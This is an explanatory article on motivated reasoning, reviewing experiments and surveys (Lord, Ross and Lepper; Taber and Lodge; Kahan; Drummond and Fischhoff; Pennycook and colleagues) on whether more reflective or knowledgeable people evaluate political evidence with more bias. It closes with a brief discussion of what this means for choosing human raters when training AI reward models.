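# Motivated reasoning and whether more reflective people are more ideologically biased

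## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only the wish to be accurate, affects how a person handles evidence. The usual example is a 1979 experiment in which the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty. They gave everyone two studies, one concluding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not, along with criticisms of each study's methods. An opponent might criticize the pro-deterrence study for its small sample and missing control variables, while a supporter might find it sound enough and make similar complaints about the other study. Kunda (1990) observed in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that the participants thought they were using statistics rationally, but their objections depended on a study's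 conclusion and not on its method. They accepted one study, discounted the other, and ended up with more polarized attitudes.

Psychologists disagree about whether more reflective people judge political evidence with less bias. Some hold that reflective, numerate or well-informed people slant evidence more than others do, because they are better at defending what they already believe. Others hold that reflection mostly helps people catch careless mistakes, on political topics as on any other, and that the apparent bias of sophisticated people has other causes. "Cognitive sophistication" is a loose label for reflection, numeracy, education and knowledge, and a finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

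### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular one. In her account, both work by changing which beliefs and rules of inference the person calls to mind.

Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. Participants who expected this relied less on first impressions, used ethnic stereotypes less when grading essays, and stuck less closely to a starting figure when estimating probabilities. The warning helped only if it came before people saw the information, which suggests that it changed how they took the information in, not just how cautiously they answered.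 But several biases persisted however people were encouraged to be accurate. In one experiment, people who expected to justify themselves made less extreme predictions than others did when given irrelevant details, apparently because they had thought about those details harder.

Directional goals bias the search. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, builds a theory of why her character suits academic work, and does not notice that she could have built the opposite case from other memories. A biased search can still be careful. Kunda describes an experiment with a probability puzzle about the colour of a car, in which people usually ignore the base rate (how common green cars were). Participants asked to answer as the lawyer for the green car company did use the base rate, and when it was low they gave much lower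 estimates of the probability that the car was green. Kunda added that the design could not show whether these "lawyers" had looked for a convenient rule or had simply thought harder.

However, people can't believe whatever they like. Kunda argued that they need a justification that would "persuade a dispassionate observer", and that they accept unwelcome conclusions when they can't find one. The capital punishment experiment fits this. Participants on both sides moved towards a single study's conclusion after reading it, but used the list of criticisms once they had seen it.

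This limit makes the role of reflection hard to predict. If people can believe only what they can justify to themselves, a person who is good at constructing justifications can believe more of what she wants to. But she is presumably also better at noticing when a justification is poor. Kunda's theory does not determine which effect is larger.

In politics, the motive researchers most often have in mind is loyalty. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. A reader's prior belief is how probable she thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence. A long-standing rival explanation, which Kunda took seriously, is that this prior belief can make a study look implausible to her even if she has no wish for the claim to be true or false.

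### What the tests of reflection measure

Dual-process theory divides thinking into two types. One, which many psychologists call System 1 or Type 1, is fast and automatic, like recognizing a teacher's face. The other, System 2 or Type 2, is slow and effortful, like working through a method for finding the square root of 19,163. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version in which the fast processes supply a default answer, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, a leading figure in this dispute, rejects equating fast thinking with bias and slow thinking with fairness. His *What is Motivated Reasoning?* points to research in which needs and goals steer systematic analysis as well as gut reactions.

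The standard measure of whether a person checks her default answers is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced. Its best-known problem runs as follows. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? "10 cents" comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* is 5 cents. The other two problems work the same way. Five machines make five widgets in five minutes, so how long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? (Five minutes, not 100.) A patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake in 48 days, so when did it cover half? (On day 47, not day 24.)

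Frederick had decent evidence that the wrong answer comes first even to people who get the problem right. In the margins of the answer sheets he found "10 cents" crossed out beside "5 cents", but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent, presumably because they had first thought of the wrong answer themselves.

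The test has only three questions, but most people find it hard. Across 3,428 respondents, mostly students, Frederick found an average of 1.24 correct answers, ranging from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, gave the test to 1,750 American adults. They averaged 0.65, and only 13 per cent solved the bat-and-ball problem. Two correct answers put a person in the top fifth of that sample, so someone described as "highly reflective" in a survey of the general public may have missed one of the three questions.

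Numeracy is the ability and disposition to reason correctly with numbers, and researchers measure it with word problems too. A typical one asks what percentage of lottery tickets win if one in 1,000 does. Numeracy tests overlap with the CRT, because solving the bat-and-ball problem takes some arithmetic. In Frederick's data, CRT scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, but at only 0.24 with the verbal part. They correlated at 0.43 with scores on a short general intelligence test. These correlations are moderate, and Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, argue that the CRT also captures a tendency to avoid mental effort, which intelligence tests miss. Some later studies reduce the role of arithmetic by adding trick questions that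 need no numbers.

"Reflective" can mean three things. Capacity is what a person can work out when she tries, disposition is how readily she tries without prompting, and an act of reflection is one occasion on which she does. Frederick compares two problems to show that people can have the capacity without using it. In one, a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. This problem has the same structure as the bat-and-ball problem, and the arithmetic is if anything more awkward (the bagel costs 12 cents), but far fewer people get it wrong, because no tempting answer comes to mind and so they calculate.

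A CRT score reflects both capacity and disposition. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, describe the underlying trait as the "ability and inclination" to override intuition when it conflicts with logic. The score does not show whether someone stopped to think about a given headline or study. If a survey finds that high scorers are more polarized, deliberation may not be the cause, because they may also differ from low scorers in knowledge, schooling or how much political news they follow. To learn what deliberation does, an experimenter has to vary it directly, for example by hurrying some participants and making others wait.

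### Three ways the gap could change

A congenial conclusion is one that agrees with the political or philosophical commitments of the person judging it. The congeniality gap is the difference in how often people accept, or correctly assess, congenial and uncongenial items of equal quality. The two main hypotheses make opposite predictions about this gap.

According to the amplification hypothesis, the gap widens as reflection rises. Researchers call this "motivated System 2 reasoning". According to the correction hypothesis, the gap should narrow, because reflection mainly improves accuracy and most errors come from too little thinking. Its slogan, "lazy, not biased", comes from the title of a paper by two psychologists who favour it. Kahan tested the two views against each other in a single experiment. He reasoned that political disagreement about a piece of evidence should fade as CRT scores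 rise if motivated reasoning is a product of quick, intuitive thinking, but grow if people use their reasoning to hold beliefs that signal loyalty to their group.

A third possibility is that the gap is about the same for everyone. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on people's tendency to favour their own side when they evaluate evidence, generate it or test hypotheses with it. They concluded that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one task people produced more arguments for their own position than against it, and Stanovich and colleagues report that the imbalance was unrelated to cognitive ability. This is limited support for a constant gap, because intelligence is not the same as the disposition that the CRT is meant to capture. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests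 miss* also ties the finding to university samples, which contain few people of low measured ability, and a relationship that is visible in the whole population can disappear when the range of ability is this narrow.

Some invented numbers show how the three patterns differ. Suppose people with low and high CRT scores read data summaries that each have one correct interpretation. That interpretation suits the reader's politics in half of the summaries and goes against them in the other half, and the two halves are equally difficult. The entries are the percentages of summaries interpreted correctly, and each gap is in percentage points.

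| Pattern | Low CRT, congenial | Low CRT, uncongenial | Gap | High CRT, congenial | High CRT, uncongenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 55 | 40 | 15 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Correction | 55 | 40 | 15 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| Constant gap | 55 | 40 | 15 | 80 | 65 | 15 |

In every row, high scorers are more accurate than low scorers on both kinds of item, so evidence that reflective people make fewer mistakes is not evidence against amplification. The rows differ in whether the gap between the two kinds of item grows by 25 points from low to high scorers, shrinks by 10, or stays the same. Statisticians call a change in the gap an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (here, congeniality) depends on another (here, reflection).

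The rival camps do not always test exactly these predictions. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand expect reflective people to show better discernment, which is how well a person separates true from false whatever the political slant, for both congenial and uncongenial headlines. That would hold if the gap shrank, but it could also hold if the gap stayed at 15 points. From the amplification hypothesis they derive a stricter prediction than a widening gap, that reflective people should be more inclined to believe false headlines that suit them. The correct verdict on such a headline is the uncongenial one, so the 50 in the table's top row would have to fall below 40. A study could refute that prediction without refuting the milder one that the gap widens.

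Summaries of the field have the same ambiguity. Yilmaz and Ståhl see a growing consensus that analytic thinking usually improves reasoning about scientific and dubious claims, "or at the very least does not accentuate bias". The first part of this claim is compatible with every row of the table, while the second rules out amplification but leaves both correction and a constant gap possible.

### Why developers of AI systems might care

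Companies that train AI systems commonly collect human ratings of the systems' answers. They use these to build a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the AI on its predictions. Developers can check arithmetic answers against a key, but ethics and philosophy have no answer key, and one proposal is to use the considered verdicts of reflective people instead. Frederick discusses an older form of this idea at the end of his paper. He credits Stanovich and West with the argument that if more intelligent people more often give the standard answer to a problem, the other answers cannot be equally good, and he cites Robert Sternberg's reply that people with high test scores have "no monopoly on truth". Frederick thought it depends on the decision. It is sensible to copy a brilliant neighbour's choice of mortgage, but Einstein's taste for apples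 is no reason to prefer them to oranges. For arguments with a political or moral slant, whether to rely on reflective raters also depends on which pattern holds. Under correction, choosing raters with high CRT scores would improve judgement and reduce slant. Under a constant gap, it would improve judgement but leave the slant unchanged. Under amplification, the raters would be more accurate on average but would give a larger advantage to conclusions they already held, and a developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss this.

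## Experiments on how people rate welcome and unwelcome evidence, 1979 to 2013

Later researchers have closely reproduced the biased ratings from the capital punishment experiment, but most of those who tested whether opinions actually moved further apart did not find that they had. Some also studied which people show the bias most, comparing them first by political knowledge and later by how reflective they were.

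### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, selected 48 participants from a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates. All 48 had strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in support and half opposed. They read two invented studies, one that followed murder rates over time and one that compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method could not explain how the students rated the studies.

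Each student first read a card that gave only a study's result, and reported on a scale from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their opinion. Next they read a fuller account, with the study's method, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. They rated the study's quality and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in an essay, and again reported any change of opinion. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

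The criticisms were open to dispute. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) adapted the materials for a replication. In that version, critics of the comparison between states complain that ten other pairs of states might have given the opposite result, and the researchers who made the comparison reply that they tried another ten and found much the same. Readers could remember whichever of the two suited their view.

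The table gives the average ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study. The 2014 columns come from 118 people whom Guess and Coppock recruited online and put through the same procedure.

| Conclusion of the study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions deter murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Executions do not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
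| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

Both sides preferred the study that agreed with them in both years, and the gaps in ratings are very similar even though the experiments were 35 years apart. People can show such a gap without rating the study they prefer favourably. The opponents in 1979 rated the study that agreed with them at −0.3, slightly below neutral, and their bias lay in rating the other one much lower. The supporters in 2014 gave even the study that disagreed with them a mildly favourable rating.

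How students said their opinions had changed also depended on how much they had read. After seeing only the result cards, supporters said the anti-deterrence study had moved them 0.7 points against capital punishment, and opponents said the pro-deterrence study had moved them 0.4 points in favour of it. After reading the full accounts, with criticisms and replies, supporters instead said the anti-deterrence study had left them 0.7 points more in favour, and opponents said the pro-deterrence study had left them 0.9 points more opposed. This fits Kunda's point that people need a justification. People who can supply more arguments of their own might find one more easily, but the experiment did not compare more and less sophisticated students.

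### Arguments about guns and affirmative action

If people reject unwelcome arguments by looking for faults in them, they should spend longer on those arguments than on ones they like. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) reported two experiments in which people took longer over arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder at refuting them and judged them weaker. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) looked for the same behaviour in political disputes and asked whether it was stronger in people who knew more about politics. They expected it to be, because knowledge gives a person "greater ammunition" against unwelcome arguments.

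Taber and Lodge's participants were 262 students in introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University, divided between two nearly identical studies. Each student took a 17-question test of political knowledge, with questions such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. Taber and Lodge compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third. The students rated the strength of eight arguments about either gun control or affirmative action, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The arguments came from publications by interest groups and political parties. Taber and Lodge edited them to be similar in length and complexity, and found in pretests that students rated the two sides about equally strong overall.

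To encourage fairness, the experimenters asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which is the kind of accuracy goal that Kunda describes. The computer recorded how long each student took to rate each argument after opening it.

On average, the students spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with than on those they agreed with, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions spent about four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25 to 50 per cent. Students with little knowledge and weak opinions spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.

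Taber and Lodge asked the students in the second study to write down their thoughts about four of the arguments, to test whether the knowledgeable students had taken extra time in order to give the other side a fair hearing. These students wrote more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with than about ones they agreed with, and almost all of their thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with were hostile. The pattern was weaker among less knowledgeable students.

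In a separate task, the students could choose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organization each came from. Knowledgeable students picked arguments from organizations on their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Those who opposed gun control opened, on average, six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

Knowledge had a less uniform effect on the ratings of argument strength. Taber and Lodge subtracted each student's ratings of the arguments against a policy from their ratings of the arguments for it, then calculated the slope of this difference against the student's support for the policy. Both were measured from 0 to 1. A slope of zero means that prior opinion made no difference to the ratings, and a slope of 0.5 means that the difference was higher for the firmest supporters than for the firmest opponents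 by half of its range.

| Issue and study | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first study | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Affirmative action, second study | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gun control, first study | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gun control, second study | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The difference between the knowledge groups is statistically significant for affirmative action in both studies and marginally significant for gun control in the second. In the first study, the least knowledgeable students were just as biased about gun control as the most knowledgeable. Each cell has only 17 to 24 students, so the individual slopes are imprecise. Three of the four comparisons still match Taber and Lodge's prediction, and the reading times, listed thoughts and choice of arguments are consistent with it.

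These results concern knowledge, though, and a student can know the rules of Congress without habitually checking her first impressions. Steinmetz and Asbrock (2025), in *From political to democratic sophistication*, make this objection to the whole literature on bias among the politically sophisticated. They argue that researchers often define sophistication as a way of thinking about politics but measure it with questions about political facts. They suspect that attachment to a party would explain the bias better. Taber and Lodge compared students by knowledge and by strength of opinion separately, so their ratings leave that possibility open. Some of the bias among the knowledgeable could come from caring more about the issues.

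### Whether opinions really move apart

Lord and colleagues measured polarization by asking students how much their opinions had changed, rather than by measuring their opinions before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found self-reported polarization on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication of the 1979 experiment has found polarization when comparing opinions before and after. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) counted a change as genuine polarization only if someone moved from a moderate position to an extreme one, not from a neutral position to a moderate one. They found that mixed evidence does produce genuine polarization, but infrequently.

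Taber and Lodge thought that earlier researchers had missed polarization because they used dull arguments and measured opinions with a single question, which left people at the end of the scale no room to become more extreme. They used livelier arguments and a six-question scale, and found polarization. After rating arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable students held opinions about 27 per cent more extreme than before, compared with about 20 per cent for the least knowledgeable, so polarization on this task hardly depended on knowledge. On the other tasks only the knowledgeable students polarized, and two of those results were significant only by a lenient standard. Taber and Lodge also had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading any arguments, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions again.

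Guess and Coppock's main objection to the 1979 experiment is also that it lacked a comparison group. Every student read one study on each side, so the results cannot show how either study affected anyone's opinion. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read between zero and two studies on each side. The 118 people who read one of each reproduced the classic result. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points away from it.

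Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a different result. Among people whose initial opinions were not extreme, each study that found a deterrent effect raised belief in deterrence by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.24. Among people with extreme opinions, the corresponding estimates were a rise of 0.15, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and a fall of 0.31. The changes were small, but people moved towards the evidence. Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, and found no convincing case of people moving away from the evidence. A later note, *Errata*, corrects eight errors in the published article, none of which changes a conclusion.

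In a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that researchers often confuse disliking evidence with being unmoved by it. A reader can dislike an argument and give it a low rating, yet still move slightly towards its conclusion. In one of his examples, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Support for the tax rose by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale, among Democrats as well as Republicans. Policy professionals in a separate sample, including Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers, responded the same way. They did not split along party lines, although they presumably know more about politics than first-year students do. Coppock also reports that, across his experiments, better- and less-educated people respond to information by about the same amount.

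Velez and Liu (2024) designed the experiment in *Confronting Core Issues* to meet an objection that a defender of Taber and Lodge could raise, that few people care enough about a flat tax to resist an argument for one. Velez, who trained at Stony Brook, where Taber and Lodge worked, describes the project in *The Fairest Test*. They asked each participant which issues mattered to them and used the language model GPT-3 to write counterarguments to that person's own position. Politely worded counterarguments made people less certain and weakened their attitudes, even on issues they cared about deeply. Vitriolic counterarguments produced polarization. Hostility therefore seems to matter a good deal, and a reader whose views harden after an insult may be reacting more to the insult than to the evidence.

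Polarization therefore does occur, but it is unusual. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that it can occur even when people evaluate evidence without bias. Experiments find much more consistently that people rate congenial evidence higher than uncongenial evidence. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students may have learned as much from uncongenial arguments as anyone else did, despite scoring them lower, but their scores would still be a poor guide to which arguments are good.

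### Kahan's experiment on the reflection test

Kahan measured reflection, using the CRT, rather than political knowledge, and studied his national sample of 1,750 adults rather than students. He compared three competing explanations of political disagreement about facts.

The *bounded rationality position* is that quick, emotional thinking causes political bias. On this view, people pick up impressions of guns or nuclear power from those around them and don't examine the technical evidence. If this is right, people who think harder should be less politically biased.

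The *ideological asymmetry position* is also that motivated reasoning is a failure to think hard, but that it should be more common among conservatives. It draws on research that links conservative views with dogmatism and a dislike of complexity.

Kahan's results favoured the *expressive utility position*, which treats motivated reasoning as a useful skill. Suppose a woman reaches a mistaken conclusion about climate change. Nothing she does as a voter or a consumer is large enough to affect the climate, so the mistake does her no harm. But if opinions about climate have become a sign of membership in her community, her neighbours could think her stupid or untrustworthy for disagreeing with them, and she may depend on them for friendship and work. She is therefore better off reasoning her way to the belief her group holds. When everyone does this, the public fails to agree on the best evidence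 and everyone is worse off, but no individual can fix that by reasoning differently.

On this view, reflection should make the bias worse. Even an unreflective person can usually fit in with her group by copying others, but a reflective person can also rebut counterarguments and work out which side of an unfamiliar technical question suits the group. She is also more likely to notice when evidence makes the group look bad, and so to feel pressure to reject it. Kahan limits the argument to the few topics where taking a side signals loyalty to a group. Americans do not divide politically over whether pasteurization removes germs from milk, for example.

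A weak point in this account is that neighbours can reward only what they see or hear, and they don't see people's answers to an anonymous online survey. The theory works only if people carry the habit of loyal reasoning into settings where it brings them no reward.

In the experiment, participants took the CRT and then said how far they agreed that the test "supplies good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is". A control group learned only that psychologists believe this. Kahan also told a second group that people who reject evidence of climate change had scored worse than those who accept it, which would imply that climate sceptics are less open-minded. He told a third group the opposite, that those who accept the evidence had scored worse. Everyone had taken the same test, so differences between the groups' answers had to come from what they were told about who scored better.

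In the control group, left-wing and right-wing participants both gave the test an average rating of 3.0 on the six-point scale. Among participants told that sceptics did worse, the left-wing average was 3.5 and the right-wing average 2.4. Among those told that believers did worse, the averages were 2.6 and 3.1. The choice of message shifted ratings by a similar amount for liberal Democrats (0.86 points) and conservative Republicans (0.75), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Conservatives also did no worse on the CRT itself. Scores were unrelated to a combined measure of party and ideology, and Republicans slightly outscored Democrats, by 0.66 to 0.52. Both results count against the ideological asymmetry position.

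The results for reflection differed between the two messages. Kahan estimated how much the political divide over the test, relative to the control group's, widened as CRT scores rose. The estimate was 0.30 (p below 0.01) among people told that believers did worse, and −0.03, effectively zero, among those told that sceptics did worse.

Kahan also converted these estimates into percentages, comparing people who got two CRT questions right with people who got none. When the news was bad for believers, low scorers in the two parties hardly differed in how often they called the test valid. The gap between the parties was 28 percentage points larger among high scorers, with a margin of error of 19 points. When the news was bad for sceptics, both high and low scorers divided sharply by party, and the gap was only 8 points larger among high scorers, with a margin of error of 11.

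### What a result in one condition can support

The expressive utility position wrongly predicted that reflection would widen the divide under both messages. Kahan acknowledges that he did not foresee this result. His explanation is that Americans often hear climate sceptics called closed-minded but seldom hear this said of believers. The text was dense, and participants with low CRT scores may have misread the unfamiliar claim about believers or not bothered to work it out. High scorers understood it, so they knew which answer favoured their side.

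This is plausible, and it fits Kahan's view that reflective people are better at seeing what evidence implies for their group. But if low scorers showed no bias because they had misread a paragraph, high scorers may only have understood which answer was welcome, without being any more skilled at distorting evidence. Clearer wording should then produce much the same gap at every level of reflection, which is roughly what happened with the more familiar message.

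The two estimates, 0.30 and −0.03, have standard errors of about 0.10 each, so it is hard to treat them as noisy estimates of one moderate effect, and something about the messages probably did matter. But the overall evidence that CRT scores affected the ratings is weaker than "p below 0.01" suggests. Adding all six terms that involve the CRT improved the statistical model's fit by a chi-square of 12.64. The paper reports a p-value of 0.01 for this improvement, but the standard calculation with six degrees of freedom gives about 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

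The experiment is clearer evidence against the bounded rationality position. The divide did not shrink with reflection under either message, and the margin of error around the 8-point estimate leaves room for only a slight reduction. But the CRT was so hard for this sample that 60 per cent scored zero. The test could not separate the moderately reflective from the thoroughly unreflective, so a change within that group would not have shown up.

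Shorter accounts of the study tend to omit that the finding appeared under only one of the two messages. The abstract states that the highest scorers on the CRT were the most likely to show ideologically motivated reasoning, and Kahan wrote much the same in *Motivated system 2 reasoning*, a Cultural Cognition Project blog post announcing the paper. He added that he does not believe the CRT measures open-mindedness. In the paper he was more careful, saying that a single study could not show that reflection always magnifies the bias, and that a direct measure of willingness to revise one's beliefs might give the opposite result. Because the finding appeared under only one message, and the explanation for this was proposed afterwards, it needs a new test with clearer wording. The later experiment with figures on skin cream and gun control, which other teams have repeated, tests the same theory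 using numeracy instead of the CRT.

### Knowledge, reflection and intelligence

Stanovich, West and Toplak concluded that people's bias towards their own side has very little to do with intelligence, which fits neither the amplification nor the correction hypothesis. Their conclusion is compatible with Taber and Lodge's results, because political knowledge is different from intelligence. Someone with average test scores who follows the news closely may have more arguments about affirmative action ready than a clever person who ignores politics.

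Kahan's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligence makes no difference, because CRT scores overlap with intelligence. If that idea is right, the wider divide among his high scorers must come from something else, perhaps their readiness to check an intuition or the schooling that tends to go with a high score. But the estimate was near zero among participants who heard that sceptics did worse, as Stanovich and his colleagues would expect.

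The narrow range of ability in university samples could still be hiding an effect of intelligence. Taber and Lodge also studied only university students, and found that those who knew more about politics were usually more biased. But students at one university may well differ more in how closely they follow politics than in intelligence, so this finding does not settle whether intelligence would have an effect in a broader sample.

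## Surveys in which the best educated disagree most about science

National surveys cover a much wider range of ability than studies of university students do. In several American surveys, the political divide over certain scientific questions grows with education and is widest among the people who know the most science. The amplification hypothesis predicts this pattern, and the surveys did much to make it plausible.

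### Climate change and nuclear power

*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 1,540 American adults conducted in January 2010. Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They answered eight questions about basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 numeracy problems, two of which came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The researchers combined the answers into one score, so their main results cannot separate knowledge from numeracy or reflection.

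"The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks" (2012) reports that concern about climate change fell very slightly as science literacy and numeracy rose, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. The study tested the idea that people worry too little about climate change because they understand too little science, which predicts that concern should rise with both.

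Kahan and his colleagues grouped people by worldview rather than by party. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences in social rank and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective action. The first group gave climate change an average risk rating of 3.15 and the second 7.4. But the hierarchical individualists scored slightly higher on science (6.3 against 6.0) and numeracy (8.0 against 7.5).

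As test scores rose, concern rose a little among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell a little among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between them widened, but not by much. The published regression coefficients imply that typical members of the two groups differed by about 4.7 points if their scores were one standard deviation below average, and by about 5.6 points if their scores were one standard deviation above. Worldview and test scores together explained 30 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Allowing the effect of worldview to depend on test scores raised this to 31 per cent (p ≈ 0.045). People who knew little science were already deeply divided, so skill at defending a position can't be the main reason Americans disagree about the climate.

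The gap between the two groups also widened with knowledge on nuclear power, even though people with higher scores saw less risk in both groups. The decline was about twice as steep among hierarchical individualists.

Kahan and colleagues suggested that people use their knowledge to fit evidence to their group's position, for the social reasons that Kahan later set out in his paper on the CRT experiment. They called this interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental testing.

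### Six topics in the General Social Survey

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, looked for the same pattern on six topics, using the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They measured education by highest qualification, by whether a person had taken science courses at both school and college, and by score on a science literacy test. They tested whether the divide between liberals and conservatives grew with each measure. Because they ran so many tests, they discussed only results with p-values below 0.01, and the table follows that rule.

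| Topic | People analysed | Divide by qualification | Divide by science courses | Divide by science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | No clear change |
| Climate change | 141 | No clear change | Wider | Wider |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
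| Genetically modified foods | 835 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The divide between religious fundamentalists and religious liberals over stem cells, evolution and the Big Bang also widened with education in six of nine tests. Their divide over the other three topics did not clearly widen.

The climate result is the least secure, because it comes from only 141 people. The question was also a poor one for measuring disagreement with scientists. Respondents were told to assume that climate change was happening and to say how much it would concern them, but many people who disagree with scientists about climate change doubt that it is happening.

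People with higher science literacy scores were more likely on average to accept both evolution and the Big Bang. The divide over evolution still widened with literacy because the association between literacy and accepting evolution was weaker among conservatives.

Genetically modified foods were controversial at the time, but conservatives and liberals held similar views of them. Fundamentalists were less likely than others to accept the scientific view of nanotechnology, but the divide was no wider among the educated. Some religious groups had taken positions on nanotechnology, but Drummond and Fischhoff think these were too obscure for even well-educated believers to know about them. This suggests that education widens a divide only when people can find out their group's position. In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement of the study, Fischhoff called the correlations "troubling" but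 said that he and Drummond could only speculate about the causes.

### Seventeen scientific statements

Climate change and evolution may be unusual. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres argued that researchers had drawn conclusions about science in general from a few famous disputes. They chose 17 statements that a separate group had judged politically divisive, on subjects such as vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and the heritability of IQ. They put the statements to two samples, of 691 and 1,018 Americans.

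The parties disagreed less than people had expected. Ideology correlated above 0.2 with only five of the 17 beliefs in the first sample and three in the second. Its correlation with overall acceptance of the scientific positions was about −0.15 in both samples, so conservatives accepted slightly fewer of them. Scores on a 12-question test of basic science correlated with overall acceptance at about 0.37.

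Religiosity had an even stronger correlation, at −0.44, but its direction varied by topic. In the second sample, religious people were more likely than others to accept that IQ is heritable. Pennycook and colleagues call science knowledge the most consistent predictor, and people who knew more science did not tend to reject the scientific position on any topic. But ideology was a better predictor than science knowledge on a group of four topics where liberals tend to hold the scientific position: global warming, evolution, the Big Bang and whether sex is strictly binary.

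To test the amplification hypothesis, the researchers combined three measures into a score for cognitive sophistication: the CRT, a questionnaire about willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence, and a test of whether people find randomly generated sentences profound. They correlated this score with each belief, separately for Democrats and Republicans. A positive number in the table means more sophisticated members of the party were more likely to accept the scientific position.

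| Topic | Democrats, first sample | Republicans, first sample | Democrats, second sample | Republicans, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| The Big Bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Sexism and the gender pay gap | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Vaccine safety | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Safety of genetically modified foods | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

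Across all 17 topics, both parties and both samples, 40 of the 68 correlations were significantly positive, 22 were not significant and six were negative. Three of the negative ones concerned a statement that some transgender people transition back. This is literally true, but people may have read it as a claim that transitioning back is common. The other three came from Republicans in the second sample, on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. The researchers had planned to exclude 453 people in that sample who failed an attention check, but kept them in and report that this hardly affected the correlations.

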